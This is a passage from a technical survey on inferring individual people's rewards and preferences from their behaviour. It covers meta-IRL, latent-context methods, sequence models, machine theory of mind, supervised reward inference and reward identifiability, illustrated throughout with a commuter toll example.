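GRID did best, but the difference in reward between it and a driver with a single wrong preference is well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit may therefore come from starting with a competent driver who doesn't have conflicting habits.

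GRID was also given each demonstrator's true reward at every step, an advantage over behavioural cloning and AIRL, which saw only behaviour. Chang and colleagues say that the rewards could come from IRL instead, but that the result would then depend on how good those rewards were. They leave it to future work to learn the shared and personal parts directly from behaviour. So far, GRID divides known rewards, which is an easier problem than discovering them.

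### Starting points that adapt quickly

The personal part doesn't have to be a separate piece of the model. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) looks for starting weights θ from which a few steps of ordinary training produce a good reward for a new task. With a single step, the objective is to minimise

Σ_i L_i^test(θ − η ∇L_i^train(θ)),

where L^train is the negative log-likelihood of a few demonstrations of task i, L^test is the same for other demonstrations of that task, and η is the step size. This extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method for finding starting points that adapt quickly. Training judges the weights only after they have adapted, so θ needn't predict anyone well as it stands.

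The starting point matters mostly because it determines which changes are easy. Suppose the model starts at the midpoint between hurried and thrifty weights, (0.15, 0.5625), and a hurried newcomer takes route A on all four trips at the $4 toll. One step of size 0.01 on the raw weights raises the forecast for route A from 50% to 77%. At the $8 toll, however, the new weights give a forecast of 28%, when the true figure is 73%. The step moved the weights along (15, −4), the difference between the two routes at the $4 toll, but commuters' weights differ along another direction. If a network's starting weights include a unit for u, one step of size 1 on that unit moves u from 0 to 1. The forecasts then become 88% at the $4 toll and 73% at the $8 toll, both correct.

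This kind of training needs demonstrations already grouped by task or person. According to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues on latent contexts, the 2018 method was also limited to problems small enough to list every state in a table.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes the easy directions explicit. A neural network computes a list of features φ(x), which everyone shares, and each person i has a list of weights w_i:

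r_i(x) = w_i · φ(x)

The reward is linear in the personal weights but can be nonlinear in x. For the commuters, the features could be the average reward and half the difference between the hurried and thrifty rewards, with personal weights (1, u). Once the network has learned the features, fitting a new person's weights is the same convex problem as fitting a linear reward. This keeps the main advantage of linear rewards, and a designer doesn't have to guess the features. The fit will still be poor for a person whose tastes depend on something missing from φ, however much data they provide.

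The evidence for reward features comes from stated preferences. People choose between two answers from a language model, and the reward model predicts that person i prefers answer x to answer y with probability sigmoid(r_i(x) − r_i(y)). The formula is the same as for the two routes, but the data are much easier to use because each comparison shows both options and no planner is needed. To infer a preference from a recorded journey, the researcher must know what else the traveller could have done and where it would have led. Success with comparisons therefore doesn't show that the same design would recover individual rewards from demonstrations.

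### Inferring a latent context from a demonstration

A model that has to retrain for every newcomer is slow. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, instead train a network to read a demonstration and output a description of the demonstrator's goal. Their method, PEMIRL, has three networks:

- The encoder q(z | τ) reads a trajectory τ and gives a probability distribution over the latent context z, which may be a single number or a list.
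- The reward f(s, a, z) depends on the context as well as on the state and action.
- The policy π(a | s, z) produces behaviour for a given context.

The training data need no labels for tasks or people. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample some demonstrations and use the encoder to draw a z for each.
2. Run the policy with each z, keeping z fixed for the whole trajectory.
3. Adjust the encoder and the reward so that the encoder can recover z from the policy's trajectories.
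4. Adjust the reward as in AIRL, with z as an extra input to the discriminator.
5. Improve the policy.

For a newcomer, the encoder draws z from one demonstration, and f(s, a, z) is then that person's reward.

### Why the model needs an information term

Step 3 is needed because AIRL could otherwise ignore z. Suppose half the town is hurried and half is thrifty, and the encoder assigns two values of z at random. Commuters with either value then take route A half the time when the toll is $4. A reward that ignores z and predicts 50% matches both z groups perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the demonstrations provides no training signal to improve the encoder.

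Yu and colleagues therefore maximise

−E_z[KL(p_E(τ | z) ‖ p_f(τ | z))] + E[log q(z | τ)].

The first term compares the distribution of the demonstrators' trajectories, p_E, with the distribution that the reward predicts, p_f. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The second term, the information term, averages over the model's own trajectories and is high when z can be inferred from each trajectory. Up to a constant, it is a lower bound on the mutual information between z and behaviour.

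In the town, a reward that ignores z makes the information term log 0.5 = −0.69, because a trip gives no information about z. If z separates hurried from thrifty commuters, one trip is enough to identify z correctly 88% of the time, and the term rises to −0.37, a gain of 0.33 from using z.

But the term favours any difference that shows up in behaviour, including exaggerated ones. If z separates the two types correctly, each trajectory is a single trip, and both terms count equally, the objective is highest when the model predicts that hurried commuters take route A 97% of the time, although the true figure is 88%. The exaggeration shrinks with longer trajectories, because real behaviour then identifies z almost perfectly and exaggerating the difference adds little to the term.

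Short trajectories can also cause the kind of leak that may have inflated PRISM's scores, because the encoder receives the same trajectory that the reward has to explain. If each traveller has only one trip, z could record the route taken, and both terms would reach their maximum of zero. A fair test has to use trips that the encoder hasn't received.

Yu and colleagues' derivation also shows why training can be unstable. The update that makes the reward depend on z uses trajectories from the current policy, and it is unbiased only if that policy is already optimal for the current reward. In practice, the reward keeps changing and the policy lags behind it. The algorithm also needs samples of z from the population, whose distribution is unknown, so it uses the encoder's outputs for the demonstrations. These approximate the true distribution only once the encoder and reward are fully trained.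 If the encoder picks up a superficial difference early in training, such as the starting position, the reward can learn to depend on it, which makes the difference even easier for the encoder to recover.

The latent context z does not have to describe a goal either. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out a general version in which starting positions and transition dynamics may also depend on z. Yu and colleagues assume that only the reward depends on it, so unrecorded roadworks would again look like a preference.

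### How well one demonstration works

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated tasks, such as steering a point around a barrier and pushing a mug to a target. The tasks varied in the target position or the direction of movement. The demonstrations came from algorithms trained on the true rewards. Given a single demonstration of a new target, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as two imitation methods that also used a latent context. AIRL without a context did much worse on all four tasks.

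PEMIRL's advantage appeared when the researchers changed the environment after the demonstration, either by moving the barrier to the other side of the maze or by shortening and disabling two legs of a four-legged robot called the ant. The table shows the average true reward, where higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | −5.4 | 331 |
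| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −47 |
| Imitation with a latent context | −28.6 | −28 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's shared reward | −29.1 | −76 |

All the copied policies still headed for the side where the opening used to be. PEMIRL had learned a reward for reaching the target, so a new policy could find another route. This is strong evidence that a latent context can carry a goal into a new environment when the goals are as distinct as places in a maze. Differences between people doing the same job are a harder test, and a latent context made predictions worse for the Arctic ships.

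PEMIRL can also require a lot of training. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared it with their own method on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks. PEMIRL's average success rate was 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the amount of training it needs across many tasks, given a fixed training budget, so the figure reflects PEMIRL's efficiency more than what it could eventually learn.

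Their method, MPG, splits the reward into a general part and a part for the target task:

R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) = d(s_t, a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_t+1)]

The general part d is a discriminator trained on all the tasks. Given a demonstration, it estimates whether an action in a state belongs to an expert doing the same task. Training pairs from the same task count as matches, while pairs from different tasks and the robot's own attempts count as mismatches. The other part, p, estimates how many steps the robot is from the nearest state an expert would visit. It is zero in the experts' states and can rise by at most a fixed amount per step, so a robot that has strayed earns reward for every step back towards those states.

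MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time, on average 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine rival methods on each task. Removing either part of the reward or the demonstrations of related tasks made MPG worse. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, it no longer had a clear advantage, as one would expect if the related tasks mainly make up for missing data.

However, MPG's task-specific part differs from the commuters' personal rewards. When summed along a trajectory, the terms in p cancel, leaving only the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. These terms guide the robot back to expert behaviour but do not describe how demonstrators' goals differ. That information has to come from the demonstration given to d.

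The competing method with the best average in this comparison, at 40.7%, was a policy that used a demonstration to predict the next action directly, without learning a reward. Liu and Zhang suggest that, when demonstrations are few and conditions vary widely, inferring a reliable reward can be harder than learning what to do.

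## Sequence models that predict behaviour from past behaviour

A sequence model can adapt to a commuter without inferring what she wants. It takes her earlier trips and today's conditions as input and outputs a probability for each route. The modeller doesn't have to choose features, decide how many types of people there are, or assume that people pursue their goals sensibly. If a hurried commuter rarely takes route A because she wrongly believes it takes 40 minutes, the model can predict her next choice from her past trips alone.

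Even one or two past choices can make the next one much easier to predict. In the town with equal numbers of hurried and thrifty commuters, a model with one shared reward function gives route A a 50% probability every day at the $4 toll. But most of the people who take route A on a given day are hurried, so 79% of everyone who takes it that day takes it again the next. Of those who take it two days running, 87% take it on the third. A sequence model can learn both figures from the records alone, without a built-in distinction between hurried and thrifty commuters.

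Histories also contain patterns that have little to do with goals. If a commuter strictly alternates between the two routes, a reward function based on minutes and dollars can predict her choice no more than 50% of the time, while a sequence model can predict it almost perfectly. A designer could get the same result by adding yesterday's route to the state, but would first have to suspect the habit.

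### Learning from the next action

Training maximises the probability of each recorded action given everything before it:

Σ_i Σ_t log p(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t−1, a_t−1, s_t),

where i runs over people and t over their decisions. This is the same log-likelihood that researchers use to score models on held-out data, so sequence models train directly on the measure that later judges them. The score is highest when the forecast equals the share of people with that history who go on to take the action. This is why the model learns the 79% in the example, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

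A recurrent network compresses the history into a fixed list of numbers and updates the list after each decision. A transformer keeps a separate representation of every past decision and combines them by attention. For the current decision it computes a query q, and for each past decision j a key k_j and a value v_j. The output is a weighted average of the values:

Σ_j w_j v_j, with w_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m).

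Suppose a commuter took route A on three of four past trips at today's toll. If the value is 1 for route A and 0 for route B, and the four keys match the query equally well, the output of attention is 0.75. Trips at other tolls can get less weight. Later layers turn the attention output, which summarises the commuter's past choices, into a forecast.

The right forecast depends on the town. If everyone there is either hurried or thrifty, someone who took route A on three trips out of four is almost certainly hurried, and the chance that she takes it next time is 87%. In a town where every rate of using route A is equally common, the same record gives 67%. The network's weights therefore act as a prior learned from the population, much like the hierarchical prior on rewards.

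### What is lost without a reward

An engineer can't read the value of a minute directly from a sequence model, but can approximate it by raising the toll in the input until the forecast for route A falls to 50%. For a hurried commuter, this should happen at $12, or $48 an hour. This estimate is reliable only if the training data included similar tolls.

A sequence model also doesn't give a planner a reward function to optimise. A navigation service that copies a hurried commuter's choices sends her down route B on 12% of days, for an average reward of −5.24. With her reward function, the service could always choose route A, for a reward of −5. This is an improvement if her trips on route B are mistakes, but not if she had reasons for them that nobody recorded.

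Over long forecasts, small errors at each step also add up in any model that copies actions. A sequence model has the added problem that it takes its own predictions as input, as if they were real history, so one wrong turn can change its implicit estimate of who is travelling. Because it is trained only on real histories, it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

A transformer can also be trained to output rewards. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate imperfect demonstrations, added increasing amounts of noise to it, and trained a transformer to give the noisier trajectories lower total reward. They report a correlation of up to 0.99 with the true reward on simulated tasks. Each step's reward depends on the steps around it, including later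 ones, so it is harder to interpret than a reward that depends only on a state and an action. The method also assumes that noise always makes behaviour worse, and it learns a single reward for the task rather than how rewards differ between people.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to model other agents from their behaviour alone. They wanted to avoid the assumption, common in IRL, that agents are rational planners with some noise. ToMnet has three parts:

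- The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together.
- The mental state net combines this summary with the current episode so far.
- The prediction net uses both results and the current state to predict the next action, the object the agent will end up taking, and the places it will visit.

The first agents moved on a grid, each with randomly drawn, fixed probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. In one population nearly every agent had a single favourite action, and in another most agents mixed all five. By Bayes' rule, seeing an agent take an action once should raise the predicted probability that it takes that action next from 20% to 96% in the first population, but only to 25% in the second. ToMnet's forecasts came close to these optimal ones. A network trained on one population did worse on another, as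 expected of a learned prior.

The next agents planned perfectly, and each strongly preferred one of the four objects in its grid. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, even if the network was trained to predict only the next action. The summary therefore contained the agents' goals, although the network had not been trained to infer a reward.

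The researchers then penalised movement heavily for a fifth of the agents. ToMnet learned to distinguish a strong preference from a convenient choice. After one episode in which an agent took a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from any position. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would probably take whatever was nearest next time.

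In the hardest tests, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 others. It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. In another test, objects sometimes swapped places out of an agent's sight, and ToMnet learned to predict that an agent that hadn't seen the swap would act on its outdated belief.

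Still, a sequence model's internal summary is not always readable. For the neural-network agents, a summary of two numbers was too small to train well, and the researchers found it difficult to see any structure in a summary of eight. The groups became clear only after the researchers added a penalty on the amount of information in the summary. All the agents were also simulated, and the 120 new agents differed from those used in training only in the random seed they were trained with. The tests therefore show that ToMnet adapts to new members of a familiar population, which is easier than adapting to agents from an unfamiliar one.

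Later work extended the design. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers agents' social relationships and predicts where an agent is heading with over 80% accuracy, and Trait-ToM, which stores what it learns about an agent in rapidly changing network weights instead of a list of numbers. According to *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), the success of large language models then led researchers to explore how well these models could reason about minds. Much of that work tests models on written stories and questions, not on predicting what a particular person will do from their past behaviour.

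### Learning the inference from known rewards

A network can also learn to output the reward itself, if the training data include the answers. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use a set of tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. Their method, SRI, works in three stages:

1. A transformer encodes each recorded trajectory, which can consist of observations without actions.
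2. A second transformer, designed for unordered sets, combines the encodings into one description of the task, ψ.
3. A small network takes ψ and any state s, and predicts the reward of s.

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. The labelled states don't have to come from the trajectories, and ideally they cover everywhere a new policy might go. For a new task, the model needs only the behaviour.

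The method makes no assumption about how goals produce behaviour. If people in the training data point at the object they want, the network can learn what pointing means, whereas IRL would infer a reward for the pointing itself.

With squared error, the best possible prediction for each state is its average reward given the behaviour. Models with reward types use the same kind of average to plan for a newcomer. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, SRI's rewards converge to these averages and the expected return of its policies converges to the highest that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best fit, that the network can represent the average reward, that the labelled states cover the whole state space, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. It gives no guarantee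 for a fixed amount of data. SRI also can't recover what the behaviour doesn't reveal, and returns an average over the possibilities instead.

The researchers tested SRI on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 labelled states per task. The score is 1 if the object or the hand finishes at the goal and 0 if it gets no closer. In one experiment the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the target and never touched the object. A policy trained on SRI's reward scored 0.82, against 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less, but they were given only the demonstrations and not the labelled tasks, so their failure mainly shows how useful the labels are.

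SRI also matched or beat an earlier method on a grid benchmark where the simulated demonstrators had biases such as short-sightedness. The earlier method learned a model of the demonstrator's planning and then worked backwards from it. In this test, SRI received each demonstrator's complete policy and 5,000 training examples.

Schwarzer and colleagues also trained versions of the network to predict the right action or the goal's position instead of the reward. This is an unusually direct comparison between learning rewards and learning behaviour, because the architecture and demonstrations are nearly the same. The table shows the scores when the demonstrations only circled a wrong position. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.96 on reaching and 0.90 on picking and placing.

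| Robot task | Training tasks | Labels per task | Predicting rewards | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reach | 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Pick and place | 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Pick and place | 80 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Predicting actions and learning rewards worked about equally well with plenty of data, but predicting actions was far better with little data. Schwarzer and colleagues explain that a small error in a reward can change the best policy completely, because the robot may find and exploit a state that the network overvalues. A small error in a predicted action usually stays small. They still see a role for rewards, because a robot can use an old reward to train a new policy when its environment changes. This comparison didn't test that benefit, since it kept the dynamics fixed.

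The largest obstacle to using SRI on people is getting the reward labels. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the rewards and a program generated the demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions, but leave this to future work. Researchers could also assign people goals, such as fetching a particular cup, and record what they do. That might teach a robot how people move when they want a cup. It would be less useful for studying commuters, because researchers can't assign how much a person values her time, and people may behave differently when they pursue someone else's goal. SRI thus replaces an assumption about rationality with the assumption that labelled behaviour resembles the behaviour of interest.

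### Inferring a person's weights from a few choices

Preferences are easier to collect than true rewards. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer some of a person's choices between pairs of options and have it predict the next choice. These choices are preferences, not demonstrations. Each person has a linear reward with their own weights θ and chooses between two options by the same sigmoid formula as the commuters.

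Let φ_l be the difference in features between the two options in past choice l, and let z_l be 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. For a new pair with feature difference φ_q, a transformer with a single simplified attention layer predicts

P(first option) = sigmoid(m · Uφ_q), where m = (z_1 φ_1 + … + z_N φ_N) / N.

The model represents a person entirely by the vector m, which it computes from their choices. Training adjusts only the matrix U, which is the same for everyone, so the model does not have to be retrained for a new person.

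Sun and colleagues prove that this model can't recover every unseen person's weight, even from unlimited choices. In their example there is one feature, and each comparison offers one unit more or one unit less of it. As the number of choices grows, m approaches tanh(θ/2) for someone with weight θ, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.96 for a weight of 4 and 0.999 for a weight of 8. Multiplying these numbers by a fixed U can't turn them back into 1, 4 and 8. The published algebra omits a factor of two, but the conclusion still holds. With the correct factor, training on their example population gives a U of about 2.6. For someone with a weight of 4, the model then gives the preferred option a probability of 92%, when the true figure is 98%.

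The theorem covers only a single linear attention layer, which is narrower than Sun and colleagues' claim that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". In the example, the choices contain all the necessary information, since θ = log((1 + m) / (1 − m)), and a network with a nonlinear layer after the attention could learn this formula. The one-feature model also always predicts the right option and gets only the probability wrong.

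Response times offer another way around the problem. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that drifts randomly towards one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. The drift is faster when the preference is stronger. In the version Sun and colleagues use, if d is the difference in reward, the average of z is tanh(d/2) and the average response time is tanh(d/2) / (2d). Dividing the first by the second and halving the result gives exactly d. For a difference of 2, the averages are 0.76 and 0.19, and 0.76 / 0.19 / 2 = 2. If the attention layer receives this ratio in place of z, its summary is linear in θ, and a single matrix U works for everyone.

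However, the ratio requires averages over repeated choices, which Sun and colleagues get by assuming that groups of people have identical weights. Everyone must also have the same threshold. Someone who waits for twice as much evidence has half the ratio, so her preferences look half as strong, although her choices are more consistent.

In a simulation, the training population came from two clusters of weights and the test population from a third. With choices alone, the single-layer model was 93.6% accurate for new people from the training clusters and 78.3% accurate for people from the third. The accuracy of GPT-2, a larger transformer with 124 million parameters, fell from 92.5% to 69.4%. Adding response times raised accuracy on the third cluster to 89.1% for the single-layer model and 87.5% for GPT-2, but slightly lowered it on the training clusters. The theorem can't explain GPT-2's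 fall, because GPT-2 has many nonlinear layers. A more likely cause is that training on two clusters didn't require it to learn a rule that works elsewhere. Training on a wider range of people, still without response times, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The test on real people used records from 42 participants, who chose between pairs of foods and received one food from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues held out a small group and gave GPT-2 a few of the group's choices. Adding response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. These gains are promising but come from a small dataset. The model was also given each participant's own ratings of the foods as features, so it already had information about their tastes and only had to infer how they combined the ratings.

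### Recognising a person in a different task

A model that has captured something lasting about a person should predict their behaviour in a task it has never seen them do. Higashi tested this in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* with 81 people who played two versions of a game, one with two steps and one with three. At each step they chose between two actions, which led to different pictures with varying probabilities, and after the last step they either won a reward or didn't.

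A recurrent network called the encoder turns a person's record in one version into a short list of numbers. A decoder uses this list to set the weights of a second, very small recurrent network, which predicts the person's choices in the other version. Higashi trained the system on 80 of the 81 people who had played both versions, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for each person. The method builds on a 2019 study by Dezfouli and colleagues, which used a similar design to predict behaviour in other sessions of the same task.

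The comparison model was a standard learning model from psychology, with settings fitted to each person in one version and carried over to the other. Higashi's networks predicted choices significantly better in both directions. Part of this advantage does not come from information about individuals, because within a single version, a network trained only on other people also beat the psychological model with average settings. There is better evidence of individuality in the tests where Higashi predicted one person's choices using another's list, since accuracy fell as the distance between the two lists grew.

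Most of these scores measure one choice at a time, with the person's real history as input. When the personalised networks played the game themselves, so that their own earlier choices determined what happened next, their total winnings correlated with those of their human counterparts at 0.67 in one direction and 0.59 in the other. The networks had therefore captured some of what distinguishes good players from poor ones.

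A second experiment used records of 60 people identifying noisy images of digits in four conditions, which combined easy or hard images with instructions to be fast or accurate. The system predicted people's responses in a new condition better than a network trained only on their own data from the old condition. It also reproduced some personal weaknesses, such as one participant's difficulty with sixes and sevens. But the system had trained on other people in the new condition and the comparison network had not, so much of the gain could come from learning how people in general respond to hard images.

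The journal's editors called the evidence solid but wanted further comparisons with other models. A reviewer of the first version, *Individuality transfer*, questioned whether it showed transfer between tasks, and the revised title refers only to task conditions. Higashi accepts that both conditions belong to the same task, and expects transfer to fail between tasks that require completely different mental functions. He also excluded 42 of the original 123 players of the game for low winnings, one-sided choices or unusual response times, so the method has not been tested on some of the people who may be hardest to predict.

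Everyone in the game was paid for the same rewards, so the lists probably describe how people play more than what they want. Higashi checked this indirectly by feeding the encoder records from 1,000 simulated players. The lists varied with how quickly a player learned from outcomes and how consistently it chose the better option. A later preprint, *Low-dimensional latent spaces identify the functional structure of individual behavioral phenotypes*, applies a similar approach to professional players of the video game Counter-Strike 2. It reports that two numbers account for most of the strategic variation between players, and that such lists improve predictions in new settings. These players all want to win, so here too a player's list can predict behaviour well without describing a difference in goals.

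## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Suppose half of a town's commuters take route A when the toll is $4. If one linear reward describes everyone, this split implies only that 15 w_t = 4 w_c. The weights (w_t, w_c) = (0.027, 0.1) fit perfectly, and so do (0.267, 1) and every pair in between with the same ratio. All of these pairs imply a value of $16 per hour, but they predict different responses to a change in price. At a $1 toll, the first pair predicts that 57% of commuters will take route A, and the second predicts 95%.

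Observing trips at a second toll can determine the weights, whereas more trips at the same toll wouldn't help, as with the hurried travellers. If 80% of trips at the $1 toll use route A, then 15 w_t − w_c = 1.39, and only weights of about (0.12, 0.46) satisfy both equations. The second setting must have a different ratio of time saved to toll. If route A saved 30 minutes and cost $8, both sides of the original equation would double, and every pair of weights that satisfied it would again predict 50%.

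The answer is also unique only because the modeller assumed that everyone has the same linear reward. The town that is half hurried and half thrifty produces much the same shares at both tolls, but a single reward predicts that town's response to an $8 toll very poorly.

Rawat and Rust describe this ambiguity as a basic problem for economists and machine learning researchers. The variation in tolls that identifies a reward would also let a sequence model learn how commuters respond to tolls in that range. Knowing the reward therefore helps most in situations with no close precedent in the data, where a wrong reward also does the most damage.

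### Changes to a reward that never affect behaviour

Suppose a modeller adds 3 points to the reward for reaching a bridge and subtracts 3 points for leaving it. Without discounting, every trip over the bridge gains and loses the same amount, so nobody has a reason to change route. More generally, the modeller can pick a number h(s) for each state and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is called potential shaping, and AIRL's shaping term has the same form.

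Over a trip through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_n, the added terms come to

Σ_t γ^t (γh(s_t+1) − h(s_t)) = γ^n h(s_n) − h(s_0),

because each state's h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If h is zero at the destination, only −h(s_0) remains. It is the same for every route from that starting point, so the best route stays the best.

The soft-optimal policy doesn't change either. Shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by h(s) for every action a, and the policy depends only on Q − V, so h cancels. This holds wherever the roads lead, so the original and shaped rewards produce the same behaviour on every map. This ambiguity is harmless for anyone who only wants to predict or plan routes.

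### Rewards that fit only one map

Rewards other than the true one can fit the recorded behaviour just as well but predict the wrong behaviour as soon as the map changes. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to a bridge and a right turn leads to a ferry. A commuter doesn't care which way she turns, but the rest of her trip is worth −2 by bridge and −4 by ferry, so she turns left 88% of the time. She would behave in exactly the same way if she liked turning left, with a reward of −0.13 for left and −2.13 for right, and didn't care how she crossed the river.

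If the city then swaps the two roads, so that a left turn leads to the ferry, she will turn left only 12% of the time, but the rival reward still predicts 88%. This prediction is wrong because the rival reward attaches the shaping term to an action, so the term keeps its value from the old map. If the modeller had instead attached the same two numbers to reaching the bridge and reaching the ferry, the prediction would have been right, because that version is a shaped copy of the true reward.

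Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy in one environment:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The function v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the policy π and whose value function is v. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward of the commuter who likes turning left. The formula includes the transition probabilities T, so a reward built this way may fit only where those probabilities hold.

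A map with 100 places and four possible moves from each has 400 rewards, one for each move. The probabilities of the four moves from each place add up to one, so behaviour provides only three independent numbers per place, or 300 in all. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that richer data from the same environment cannot remove them.

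### Why a more flexible reward leaves more possibilities

A larger neural network can represent every reward that a smaller special case of it can, and more. Using the larger network therefore cannot shrink the set of rewards that fit the data.

Suppose the modeller suspects that each extra dollar may not matter equally, and replaces w_c × dollars with an unknown function g(dollars), where g(0) = 0. The $4 toll now gives 15 w_t = g(4) and the $1 toll gives 15 w_t − g(1) = 1.39. These two equations have three unknowns, w_t, g(1) and g(4), so any value of w_t fits. An $8 toll would add an equation but also another unknown, g(8), as would any other new toll. To find w_t, the modeller needs days when the toll is the same but the travel times differ.

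Letting the reward change over time has a similar effect. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where v can take a different value in each state at each step. With ten steps, the map of 100 places would have 1,000 free numbers instead of 100. The paper proposes narrowing the set of possible rewards with priors based on sparsity and rank.

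If the reward instead stays the same at every step, a deadline can help to reveal it. The commuter's last decision reflects only the immediate reward and the reward for where she ends up. Her earlier decisions also reflect the choices still to come, so comparing decisions made at different times separates the immediate reward from what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward for the final state is known. When each move has a certain outcome, it is enough that she can stay at her starting point and reach every other place within d moves, and that she has at least d + 1 steps. The researcher also has to observe many trips to see how her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

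Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. This rules out the preference for turning left, so the bridge must be worth 2 more than the ferry. If the commuter does dislike turning right, that answer is wrong. Even with this restriction, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the answer is unique only if every function of the state, apart from a constant, has an expected next value that depends on what the person does. For example, the commuter's route doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so her choice of route can't show whether she enjoys sunshine.

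### Learning from several environments

Seeing the commuter's choices before and after the city swaps the two roads would settle the question. Let x be how much she prefers turning left for its own sake, and y how much she prefers the bridge to the ferry. Before the swap, her choices give x + y = 2, and afterwards they give x − y = −2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 2.

The researcher could also use the choices of another commuter who has the same reward but is less patient. If his discount factor is 0.5 and hers is 1, his choices on the original map give x + 0.5y = 1, which leads to the same solution. But the researcher would have to know both discount factors.

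Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward fits both demonstrators, up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the settings don't differ enough when someone could shape the true reward differently in each environment and end up with the same new reward in both.

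This condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check it by computing the rank of a matrix. With n states and two environments, there are 2n unknown values of v, and comparing the two policies gives a linear equation for each state and action. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if their matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also met the condition, even though they differed only in how often the agent moved at random.

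Those environments differed in every or nearly every state. A new toll or a closed bridge changes much less. If two maps differ only in where the four exits from one junction lead, the second map adds at most four useful equations. On the map of 100 places, that would leave at least 96 of the 100 free numbers undetermined.

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from behaviour, however many environments the demonstrator is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is always true when the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which evolves independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. Not knowing whether a commuter enjoys sunshine matters little for predicting her route, but it would matter for predicting where she would choose to live.

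Someone's behaviour in a new environment can be predicted without fully knowing their reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two demonstrators' behaviour gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. In a windy grid, observing four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, though the reward remained uncertain.

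The results were similar in a model of how a company invests when its productivity varies. With 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but reached only 552. Even so, two demonstrators whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour at a standard deviation of 0.6. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the data determined all three weights exactly. This is a strong argument for linear rewards when the designer knows the right features.

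### When the environments differ too little

All these results assume that the researcher knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. With a limited number of trips, two environments that differ enough to identify a reward in theory may be too similar to estimate it precisely in practice. Estimating w_c with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 460 trips at each toll when the tolls are $4 and $1, but about 320,000 at each when they are $4 and $4.10.

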